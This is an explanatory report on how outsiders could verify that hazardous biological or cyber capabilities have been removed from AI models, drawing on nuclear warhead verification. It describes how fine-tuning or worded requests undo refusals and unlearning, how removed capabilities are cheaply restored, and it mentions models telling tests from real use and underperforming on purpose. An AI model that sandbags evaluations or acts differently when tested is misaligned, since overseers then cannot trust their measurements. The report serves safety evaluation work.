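# Verifying that a dangerous capability has been removed from an AI model: lessons from warhead dismantlement

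## The problem of proving a removal without showing what was removed

A hazardous capability is an artificial intelligence (AI) model's ability to give substantial help with serious harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. Verifying its removal means confirming, from outside the company that built the model, that the model no longer has it. The verifier, who might work for a government, a treaty body or an independent testing group, wants evidence beyond the developer's word that the capability is gone. The developer does not want to reveal its trade secrets to provide that evidence, and neither party should want the check itself to spread knowledge of how to do the harm.

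Arms control has a similar, older problem. Inspectors need to know that a state is dismantling real nuclear warheads, but the state will not let them see how the warheads were built. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says this problem is more than five decades old. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) judges that checking compliance with AI rules will generally resemble arms control more than everyday oversight, because the relevant information is incomplete, sensitive and sometimes deliberately obscured.

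### Weights, training and capabilities

A large AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. They represent the strengths of the connections in a neural network and largely determine what the model produces from a given input. During training, the network processes examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage, pretraining, in which a model works through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Fine-tuning trains the resulting model further on additional data, to adapt it to a task or make it more useful. It takes less computing than pretraining, and anyone who holds the weights can attempt it.

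A model's capabilities are learned in training rather than written into the weights by hand, and they are hard to locate afterwards. One can point to the 1s and 0s that make up a text file on a disk, but *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that this is generally not possible for a piece of information in a model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of ways to erase knowledge from finished models, describes individual facts as spread over millions or billions of weights and entangled with other things the model has learned, so a change aimed at one fact can damage unrelated knowledge. A model's knowledge of pathogens therefore has no single location that a developer could delete and a verifier could then inspect.

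Recent work qualifies this picture for small networks. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) discusses other researchers' report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can read a small network's weights and name the game it learned to play, and can raise a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of its weights. The paper's own experiment gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the complete weights of small image-recognition networks as plain text, with no tools and no way to run the networks. Claude recovered real structure, but some of the apparent skill in such readings may come from recognizing a familiar layout. A network with 32-by-32 inputs and ten outputs resembles one trained on a well-known image collection even before its weights are read. Identifying what a small network learned from also falls far short of certifying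 that a model with trillions of weights lacks an ability.

For now, verifiers mostly study what a model does. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks that something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because a model that fails at a task in one attempt may manage it with more computing time, extra software around it or a better-worded request. A capability evaluation gives the model a set of tasks under chosen conditions and scores the results. Elicitation is the evaluator's effort to bring out the model's best performance.

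### Claims that developers have made

Several developers have announced that they limited a model's hazardous capabilities, but they meant different things by it. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, which, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), had guardrails that passed certain queries on cybersecurity and biology to a different model. Anthropic released the same underlying model, with some of the safeguards off, under the name Mythos. Fable 5's guardrails are an example of suppression, in which the capability stays in the weights but something keeps it from showing. Removal changes the model so that it lacks the capability, and the degree of removal depends on how hard it would be to bring the capability back. Anthropic had tried something closer to removal with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. ITPro quotes the company as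 having "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training.

The fullest public example comes from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the material used to develop Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of roughly three trillion weights, before publishing those weights for anyone to download. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the cuts. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so the measure slowed a rise in hacking ability but did not reverse it, and Moonshot claimed only a reduction.

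Two days after the announcement, Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights were public. Once they were, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model was the first with public weights to match Anthropic's June 2026 model on three new cyber ranges, which are practice networks for simulated attacks. Neither model completed the hardest range.

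That result is consistent with Moonshot's claim, because it measures the hacking ability that remained and the claim was about the difference between two versions. To check the difference, an outsider would also need the uncut version and the internal test. The training history matters too, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of an earlier one, Kimi K3. If the company cut data only from the later training, whatever K3 had already learned about hacking would have carried over. Downloading the weights would not show whether the company had also cut data from the earlier training.

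### The parties and their three secrets

A fuller check is difficult because each side needs to see things that the other has good reason to hide. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) say that a privacy problem exists if the evaluator requires information that the model's owner wants to keep private. The problem is mutual if the owner also requires information that the evaluator wants to keep private. Checking that a capability has been removed raises this mutual problem, and it also involves dangerous information that should not spread to anybody.

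The developer's secrets are its weights and its methods. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a thief who copied the weights would get most of the value of that spending. Bucknall and colleagues also count the network's architecture, the training techniques, the training data and the details of any safeguards, which could help an attacker get around them. An outsider checking a removal would want several of these. The training data could show whether the developer left a subject out, but it may also contain users' private information or expose the developer to copyright claims. Evaluators also want a version of the model without its safeguards, since otherwise they may mistake a refusal for an inability. Developers have reasons to restrict access to that version, because it would answer harmful requests from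 anyone who obtained it.

The second secret is the hazardous knowledge itself. Harack notes that testing a model's insight into biological weapons may require such knowledge. Records of the removal may also reveal it. A developer that filtered its data had to decide which documents counted as dangerous, and a list of those documents would show someone with bad intentions what to read. Unlike the weights, this knowledge may be split between the two sides, with some in the developer's files and some in the verifier's tests, so a careless exchange could leave each with more of it than before.

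The verifier also needs to protect its test questions. According to Harack, a developer who knew them could "teach to the test" and produce a model that passes while defeating the test's purpose. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the cars' software used the steering wheel's position, the speed and other readings to recognize an official test, and changed how the emission controls worked when no test was under way. An AI developer would not need a detector, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and it controls the computers on which the model runs. Most outside evaluators send their questions to those computers over the internet, so they have to trust the developer not to record the questions.

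### The warhead inspector's problem

In warhead dismantlement, the host is the state that owns the weapon, and the inspector checks it. Past arms control agreements reduced the number of missile silos, submarines and other delivery systems, which inspectors could count. They did not require anyone to verify that the warheads themselves had gone, according to Princeton University's account of its own research. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012) argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that deeper cuts will require inspectors to authenticate the warheads entering the queue for dismantlement. Otherwise a host could submit a decoy, or a weapon with some of its nuclear material held back, and get credit for disarming.

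Fetter and Cochran, in *Verifying the Authenticity of Nuclear Warheads Without Revealing Sensitive Design Information*, describe a conflict between the inspector, who wants to be sure that the objects are genuine warheads of the declared type, and the host, who wants to protect their design. Letting the inspector watch the dismantlement does not resolve this conflict. A 1969 US government report, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, concluded that demonstrating the destruction of weapons in the existing American facilities would reveal many items of classified design information even at the lowest level of intrusion. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) states the strictest form of the requirement, which is that inspectors must gain high confidence that an item is authentic while learning nothing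 about it.

Researchers have proposed instruments that release only an agreed answer, such as yes or no, and measurements designed never to record the sensitive facts. With either method, inspectors must also track the authenticated object from measurement to destruction so that the host cannot swap it for another.

### Presence and absence

A warhead inspector first confirms that a weapon is present, whereas a model's verifier has to confirm that a capability is absent. A real weapon has physical properties that instruments can register, and once the inspector has accepted an object as genuine, the remaining work is to keep track of it until it has been dismantled. (Checking whether the state has other, undeclared weapons is a separate and harder problem.) Removing a capability from a model produces no object to track. The developer still has a file of weights, which looks like the old one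 but contains different numbers.

One success at a hazardous task shows that a model has the ability, but a failure shows only that it failed on that occasion, under those conditions and with that much elicitation. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models without proof of the danger, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

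Copying makes removal even harder to prove, because a developer can alter one copy of a model and keep another unchanged, whereas dismantling a warhead leaves one fewer. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem and warns that a state that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model might be unable to convince others that it had done so.

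Another approach is to check that the removal procedure was carried out, rather than that the capability is gone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists unlearning, which uses further training or editing to erase knowledge from a finished model, among the steps that countries might promise each other to take. It suggests that inspectors could re-run part of the computation to confirm that it took place. This check would not show that the unlearning worked, and the paper rates current unlearning techniques as insufficient.

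### Four questions about any check

A check on a claimed removal has to answer four questions, and a good answer to one can leave the others open.

1. Did the verifier examine the right model?
2. Did that model lack the capability at the time?
3. Can the capability come back?
4. What did the examination disclose, and to whom?

The need to confirm which model is being tested is easy to overlook. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer has a commercial incentive to submit one version for evaluation and sell another, and that evaluators need a credible way to tell versions apart. They think this may be one of the easier parts of the problem, since an identifier need not reveal anything about the model. For a model with public weights, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, the difficulty mostly disappears because the verifier can test the same file that everyone else downloads.

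How well a test can show that a capability is absent depends on how hard the evaluators tried to elicit it, how well their tasks represent the real harm, and how the model behaves during the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Even a sound finding that a capability is absent applies only to the model as tested, and later training may restore the capability. Filtering hazardous material out of pretraining data, from which a model first learns, often takes much more computing to undo than protections added after pretraining. In the protein models tested in AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), filtering was effective and selective but did not necessarily hold up against fine-tuning. Anyone with the data and skill can try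 to restore the capability if the weights are public, whereas with private weights the verifier has to worry mainly about the developer and thieves.

Verification can expose sensitive information from both the developer and the verifier. Even a verifier that learned everything it wanted to know about a model could do harm by taking a copy of the weights, or by leaving its questions about pathogens in the developer's logs. Greater access tends to improve the evidence but increase this risk, because an evaluator who can inspect a model's internal workings can search more thoroughly for a hidden ability and also sees more of what the developer wanted to protect.

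## What it means to remove a capability from a model

A model that gives no help with a hazardous task may lack the capability, or it may have the capability but be prevented from using it. Developers have five main ways to stop a model from helping, and each leaves the model in a different state.

- Blocked by an outside filter: a separate program checks the exchanges and stops the hazardous ones. The model's weights stay as they were.
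- Refused by the model: the developer has trained the model to decline hazardous requests, but it still has the knowledge to answer them.
- Unlearned: the developer has trained or edited the finished model further, to erase the knowledge or ability.
- Never learned: the developer left the hazardous material out of the pretraining data.
- Confined and deleted: the developer arranged the training so that the hazardous knowledge collected in a small set of weights, and then deleted those weights.

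Outside filters and refusals suppress a capability. The other three methods aim to remove it, although many unlearned models have turned out to be closer to suppressed ones. An outsider who can only send questions to a model may not be able to tell the five states apart, because they can all produce the same low score.

### Filters and refusals

Anthropic tests some of its models with the filter on and off, and the difference shows how much capability a filter can hide. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model has to reproduce a known software flaw from a general description. Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.8% of the flaws with the filter off and 1.0% with it on. The older Opus 4.7 reproduced 73.1% with the filter off and 7.1% with it on. The more capable model scored lower than the older one with the filter on because that score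 mostly measured the filter.

Anthropic lets security professionals apply for exemptions from the filter, and a customer who gets one uses the same weights as everyone else. The filter offers even weaker protection when a model's weights are public, because anyone running their own copy can leave the filter out.

A trained refusal is part of the weights, so it goes along with a downloaded copy. It is still easy to undo. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, review earlier work in which cleverly worded requests, or a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, overcame refusals at negligible computing cost. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples.)

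To separate refusal from inability, Anthropic also tests "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the finished model refused to run covert influence campaigns. The helpful-only version tried, but remained well below the level needed to run one unaided.

### Unlearning and deletion

Unlearning methods change the weights of a finished model. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) write the goal of most of them as making a single sum as small as possible:

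J = λ_f · L_f + λ_r · L_r + γ · Ω

L_f is small when the model does badly on the material it should forget, and L_r is small when it still does well on the material it should keep. Ω, which some methods omit, grows as the new weights move away from the old ones. The other three symbols set how much each term counts. In the simplest version, the developer runs ordinary training in reverse on the unwanted material, so that the model gets worse at predicting it. Another method, circuit breaking, scrambles the network's internal activity in response to hazardous examples.

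The formula rewards poor performance on a chosen set of examples, but a model can perform poorly on them while keeping most of what it knew. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a capability, which further fine-tuning can quickly undo. They also cite a series of studies in which such protections failed within several hundred training steps or fewer. In their own tests, circuit breaking soon stopped working when they trained the model further on ordinary encyclopedia articles. A customer adapting such a model for an innocent purpose could therefore accidentally restore the capability.

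Confining the knowledge to particular weights and then deleting them starts earlier, during training. Maiwald and colleagues class this method with data filtering, as a way to prevent a capability rather than remove one. They see an advantage over filtering because one training run can produce two models, one with the capability for trusted users and one without it. Only this method offers a verifier a definite event, the deletion of identifiable weights. But the deletion removes the capability only if training confined the knowledge to those weights, and the developer may well have kept the complete model, since being able to keep it is part of the method's appeal.

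### Erasing data and removing an ability

The word "unlearning" covers two different requests. Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data erased, and a company may then need to remove the influence of particular records from a model. Xu and colleagues give the strict definition. Call the full training data D, the records to forget D_f, and the rest D_r. Unlearning is exact if the resulting weights have the same probability distribution as weights trained from the beginning on D_r alone. (The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give different weights.)

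That standard suits a request about records. A patient's test results, for example, appear in a few documents and cannot be deduced from the others, so the problem is solved if the model might as well never have processed those documents. The standard fits hazardous capabilities less well, because nobody can list all the records that contributed to one. Skill at finding flaws in software draws on almost everything a model has learned about programming. Xu and colleagues warn that a convenient set of examples to forget may leave out some of the sources. Even if the list were complete, a model retrained without those records might work out the same things from what remained.

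Conversely, a developer could remove an ability well enough for safety purposes while leaving traces of individual documents in the weights. That result would satisfy a verifier of hazardous capabilities but not a privacy regulator.

### Why recovery cost is the usual measure

Scores on ordinary tests can look alike across the five states, so researchers try to restore the capability and record what it takes. When O'Brien and colleagues compared circuit breaking with data filtering, the two did about equally well under ordinary questioning, but the filtered models resisted fine-tuning more than ten times longer.

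A second reason is that no removal is permanent. Anyone who holds the weights can train the model on the subject again, so removal is better judged by how much training it takes to bring the capability back. A natural baseline is the amount needed to teach the same subject to a similar model that never knew it. If the supposedly removed capability returns with much less training, some of it was probably still there.

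Xu and colleagues formalize the same idea, accepting a claim of removal only if the leftover influence stays below a stated limit on every route through which it could appear, under every kind of attack tested and at every time checked. The model must also keep enough of its other abilities, and its other behavior must not change too much. The evaluator must set these limits before judging the result. Under this definition, "removed" means removed as far as a particular list of attempts could show. Evaluators use fine-tuning in a similar way to estimate the worst a model could do, whether or not anyone has claimed a removal.

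Recovering a removed capability takes computing, data and skill. Published studies usually price only the computing, which is the easiest of the three to measure and may be the smallest expense.

### Deep Ignorance: a subject left out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues carried out the best-known test of data filtering in language models. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). One model learned from the full data. For the others, an automatic filter first removed documents that might contain knowledge related to biological threats. The stricter version of the filter discarded between 8% and 9% of documents, many of them harmless, because the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

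To measure the effect, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and built a second version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this harder version, and they showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

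Then the team tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on specialist biology texts, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this better than any models with protections added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which undid circuit breaking, had no effect on the filtered models.

Later authors describe the 10,000-step figure differently. Maiwald and colleagues cite it as the amount of training that recovers the lost performance, while O'Brien and colleagues, whose experiment stopped at that point, present it as the amount their models withstood. It is safer to read the figure as the most training tested than as a measurement of how much full recovery takes. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run would cost only about $50 in rented computing.

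O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this, arguing that someone able to run a hundred steps almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run thousands more. They expect good data to be the greater obstacle. The test questions and the specialist texts behind them reportedly cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. They leave to future work how far that difficulty would protect a model.

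The filtered models could still use hazardous information that someone else supplied. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the summary. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at this, but no combination of defenses worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the summary.

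A claim of removal is limited in what it can mean, because filtering removed facts but left the model able to read and apply them. A filtered model connected to a search engine may therefore do much of what an unfiltered one can. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search engine could find the information without the model, so the added danger would be small. That argument is persuasive when the answer is in a single document, but less so when the hard part is combining many documents or applying them to a new problem. Questions about one summary don't measure those abilities. A company that keeps its weights private could even make use of the limitation by connecting the filtered model to a restricted library for trusted users only.

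The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to obey harmful requests. Earlier teams that filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and, by design, weaker than others of their size, so the experiment does not show how well a much more capable model could work out the missing facts for itself.

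### A worked example: viral proteins

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues from AISI, the University of Oxford and elsewhere published a study that measures the loss from filtering and what it takes to reverse it. They studied protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins much as a chatbot learns from text. These models help biologists design medicines, but they could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Developers usually publish the models' weights, and some have already left viral data out of training as a precaution.

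The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, using the design of ESM-2, an existing model family. It trained some on the whole collection of proteins. For others, it first removed the proteins of certain viruses, and the strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from other organisms. Each filtered model had an unfiltered counterpart of the same size.

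One test measured how well the models could fill in hidden parts of a protein. Filtering raised errors on viral proteins at every model size. At 650 million weights, the strictest filter raised the average viral error by 0.161 nats, a standard unit for this kind of error, while the error on other proteins changed by no more than 0.008 nats at any size. Removing only the proteins of viruses that infect humans, about 0.11% of the collection, raised the viral error by 0.102 nats. Removing more than forty times as much data made that increase only a little more than 50% larger.

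In another test, the models ranked mutations by their predicted effect on a protein, and these rankings were compared with laboratory results. The loss was clear only in the two largest model sizes. The gap widened with size because the unfiltered models improved faster. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved about 36% as much as the unfiltered models on viral proteins (with a wide margin of error, from 13% to 60%) and 99% as much on other proteins.

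The 36% measures how much a model can rebuild from related knowledge. Further training on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, which the filter had never excluded, closed 63% of the filtered model's gap with the original unfiltered model. The unfiltered model gained even more from the same training, so the filtered model remained behind it.

The averages also hide large differences between viruses. On the mutation test, the largest model's agreement with the laboratory rankings (on a scale from −1 to 1) fell by 0.124 on average. It fell by 0.342 for the retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. A verifier who saw only the average would conclude that the filter had weakened the model on viruses in general, when most of the effect came from one family.

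The team then trained the filtered models on the proteins left out of their original training data, and counted a model as recovered once it matched its unfiltered counterpart. The table shows how much computing this took for the hidden-part test, on the group of viral proteins where recovery was slowest. One exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations. The prices assume $4 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. Maiwald and colleagues give the price for the largest model, and the other prices are calculated at the same rate.

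| Weights in the model | Computing to recover (exaFLOPs) | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under $1 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

Recovery on the mutation test took less compute, at 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs for the largest model, but it made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins.

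The true price could be lower, because the team tried only one general kind of fine-tuning and thinks cheaper attacks are plausible. It could also be higher, because the estimate leaves out the work of finding and preparing the data. That work is modest for proteins, since most sequences are public, but could be large in other fields. The tests also don't measure danger, since nobody has yet worked out how a score on viral proteins translates into the ability to cause harm.

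### What "durable" means at 79 dollars

The results of *Deep Ignorance* and the protein study are compatible, even though O'Brien and colleagues call filtering tamper-resistant and Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it is not durable. O'Brien and colleagues compare filtering with protections added after pretraining, which are far weaker. Maiwald and colleagues ask whether the price of undoing filtering would stop anybody, and $79 is too low to do so.

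Whether a removal counts as durable depends on whom it has to stop. For a person with little training, the main barriers are skill and data, and the price of computing hardly matters. A well-funded group has the skill, so only scarce data would slow it down. The developer is in the best position to restore the capability because it has the weights, the staff and the computers. It also had to identify the hazardous documents to filter them out, so unless it destroyed them, it already has the data it needs. If a verifier is worried about the developer's own intentions, the difficulty of finding data therefore provides little assurance.

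Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost of recovering a removed capability might become an obstacle for much larger models, because it rises with model size. The evidence does not yet show how steeply it rises. The computing needed went up roughly tenfold between 150 million and 650 million weights, but only three to six times between 650 million and 3 billion, and the team trained each model only once. The largest current models have trillions of weights. If recovering a capability in one of them cost a thousand times as much as it did in the 3-billion-weight protein model, the price would be about $79,000, a tiny fraction of what it costs to develop a leading system. That price would deter many individuals, but few companies and no government.

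For this reason Maiwald and colleagues suggest combining filtering with controls on access to the models or the data. One of their results supports controlling the data. When they removed only some viral families from the training data, the models did worse on those families and about as well as before on the rest. The knowledge was mostly specific to each family, so someone who wanted to restore it would need that family's data.

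### Anthropic's two claims about hacking ability

Hacking is a harder case than virology, because so much of it overlaps with ordinary programming. Two of Anthropic's models show the difficulty.

Anthropic's release announcement for Claude Opus 4.7 mentions in parentheses that the company tried to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, but does not give the method or the size of the effect. According to system card results listed in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, the model scored 73% on CyberGym, against 74% for its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and both scored 96% on Cybench, another set of hacking problems. Anthropic reported notable gains in software engineering over the same period, and The Decoder reports a rise from 57.1% to 80.6% on a test of reasoning about documents.

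Flat hacking scores alongside rising scores elsewhere are consistent with a successful differential reduction, but there are other possible explanations. Cybench leaves little room for improvement above 96%. On a third test, attacking the Firefox browser, the share of attempts with at least partial success rose from 22.8% to 45.2%, according to thezvi. (Anthropic's later system card for Opus 4.8 gives 35.2% for Opus 4.7, which is still a rise.) The model clearly still had considerable hacking ability after the reduction. The announcement gives no results for a version trained without the reduction, so it does not show how much the effort contributed to the flat scores.

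Anthropic took a simpler approach with Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company intentionally avoided training the model on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. The model improved at them anyway, which Anthropic attributes to the model's greater general ability. The company compares Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, its strongest model for hacking at the time. All the results below are with the filters off.

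| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs in which the model triggered a flaw (OSS-Fuzz) | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete exploits in the same test | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios solved (CyScenarioBench) | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to take control. According to Anthropic's summary of the results, Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. Opus 5 still produced six times as many working Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8, without being deliberately trained in hacking.

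AISI's tests of an earlier snapshot of Opus 5, reported in Anthropic's system card, were less reassuring. AISI judged that the model performed similarly to Mythos 5 on simulated attacks against computer networks. The model completed one simulated attack on a company in eight of ten attempts. On a better-defended network, it got one step further than any earlier model, although it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. AISI and Anthropic may have reached different conclusions because they tested different skills. Anthropic's exploit tests require the model to write new attack code for a particular flaw, whereas AISI's networks contain common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords, that the model has to find and link together. A company could therefore limit a model's ability to write new exploits while barely reducing its ability to attack networks through common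 weaknesses.

Anthropic did not claim to have removed anything from Opus 5. It chose not to train the model on hacking tasks, which is a narrower step than filtering the whole subject out of the pretraining data, and the ability still developed from general skill with software. Anthropic treats the ability as present. It uses a filter outside the model to block ordinary users' requests to write exploits or break into networks, and it lets approved security professionals use a version with fewer restrictions.

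## What capability evaluations can show about absence

Anthropic and AISI reached different conclusions about Claude Opus 5's hacking ability, possibly because they gave it different tasks. A capability evaluation is a measuring instrument, and its reading depends on how the evaluators built and used it. To conclude from a low score that a model lacks a hazardous capability, a verifier has to accept three premises:

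1. The tasks cover the capability, so a model that could help with the real harm would also do well on them.
2. The evaluators brought out the best that the model can do.
3. The model did not underperform on purpose.

If all three premises are true, the capability is absent. But the premises are hard to prove because they are claims that the evaluators missed nothing.

The third premise can fail because a model may score below its ability on a test, and its score looks like any other low score. Researchers have published more direct evidence about the other two premises.

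### Proxy questions and the WMDP benchmark

Evaluators test for a dangerous ability with proxies, harmless tasks on which a model's score should rise and fall with that ability. They use proxies because they can't ask a model to help build a biological weapon and then publish the correct answers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has 4,157 multiple-choice questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on computer security and 412 on chemistry. O'Brien and colleagues used the biology questions to test their filtered models.

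The experts who wrote the questions first mapped the stages of an attack. They then asked about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous part, is close to it or is one component of it. Time quoted one question about which feature of the Epstein-Barr virus researchers often exploit when they study herpesviruses. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question, and the team dropped any that an expert considered sensitive.

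Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. They are less sure what a high score shows, because a model may know the facts without being able to combine them into a plan. GPT-4, for example, answered 82% of the biology questions correctly, but Time reported that research up to then had found it no more useful to a would-be bioterrorist than the internet.

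A low score is reasonable evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge if it learned biology in the ordinary way, since a model that doesn't know the basics is unlikely to know the advanced material. The evidence is weaker after a removal, because the developer may have targeted the topics in the questions and left related knowledge in place. The score would then drop by more than the danger did.

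Li and colleagues checked for this by applying their own unlearning method, CUT, to Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion weights. The model's biology score fell from 76.3% to 30.9% and its computer security score from 45.8% to 29.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%, although it also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. The team had held back 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish. The model scored similarly on these and on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

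That is good evidence that the public questions track more dangerous knowledge, but both sets were written through the same process and in the same format. The material used for unlearning also included the papers that the biology questions were based on. A different kind of task, such as working out why an experiment failed, might not have shown the same drop.

Yi-34B's score of 30.9% was still better than guessing. On 1,520 questions, a model that guessed every time would usually score within about two percentage points of 25%. But the advantage may not have come from knowing biology, because *Deep Ignorance* showed that a model can beat chance on these questions by picking the longest answer.

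When the benchmark came out, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Time that it is easy to test whether a model answers questions, but that such a test might not show whether the information has been removed from the model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that CUT does not stop someone who holds the weights from teaching the model the material again.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, keeps some of its tasks entirely private to guard against teaching to the test. It regularly compares models' scores on the private tasks with their scores on the others, because a mismatch could mean that the other tasks had leaked.

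The difficulty of the tasks matters too. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a practice network called Zero Energy, in which the designers deliberately left no way in for the models to find. Both models succeeded, which is strong evidence of hacking ability. Failure would have proved much less, because a model that can't break into a well-defended network may still be able to break into a poorly defended one, so a verifier who wants evidence of absence learns more from failures on easy tasks.

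### The gpt-oss study

The second premise is about effort. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers tried to make the most dangerous version they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers of such models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Those figures reveal little about what the model could do after an attacker had retrained it.

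The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, suitable data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing. They trained others to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, using OpenAI's best methods and letting the model use a web browser or other software. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

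One biology test requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the version trained for biology scored above the expert level of about 20%. A verifier who tested only the released model would have seen no sign of this capability. The biology-trained version still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the team had built training data for that skill.

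The main comparison was with OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four further tests run with SecureBio, the two models were about equal on average.

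Retraining for hacking made little difference. The model's score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance, and the score stayed below o3's. The researchers also tested models on five practice networks, four of them rated easy, and no model succeeded on any of them without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field.

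This kind of study tests more than questions do, because questions measure only what a model does as delivered. Further training can remove refusals, give the model practice with tools and bring out an ability it rarely displays. If a capable team tries all this and the model still fails, the second premise becomes much more believable. If the model succeeds, the training may have taught it something new, so evaluators again need to compare it with a similar model that never had the capability.

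Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated the worst case because their training sets were small, the software around the model was simple, and they did not try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data.

The number of attempts matters as well. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

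1 − (1 − p)^k

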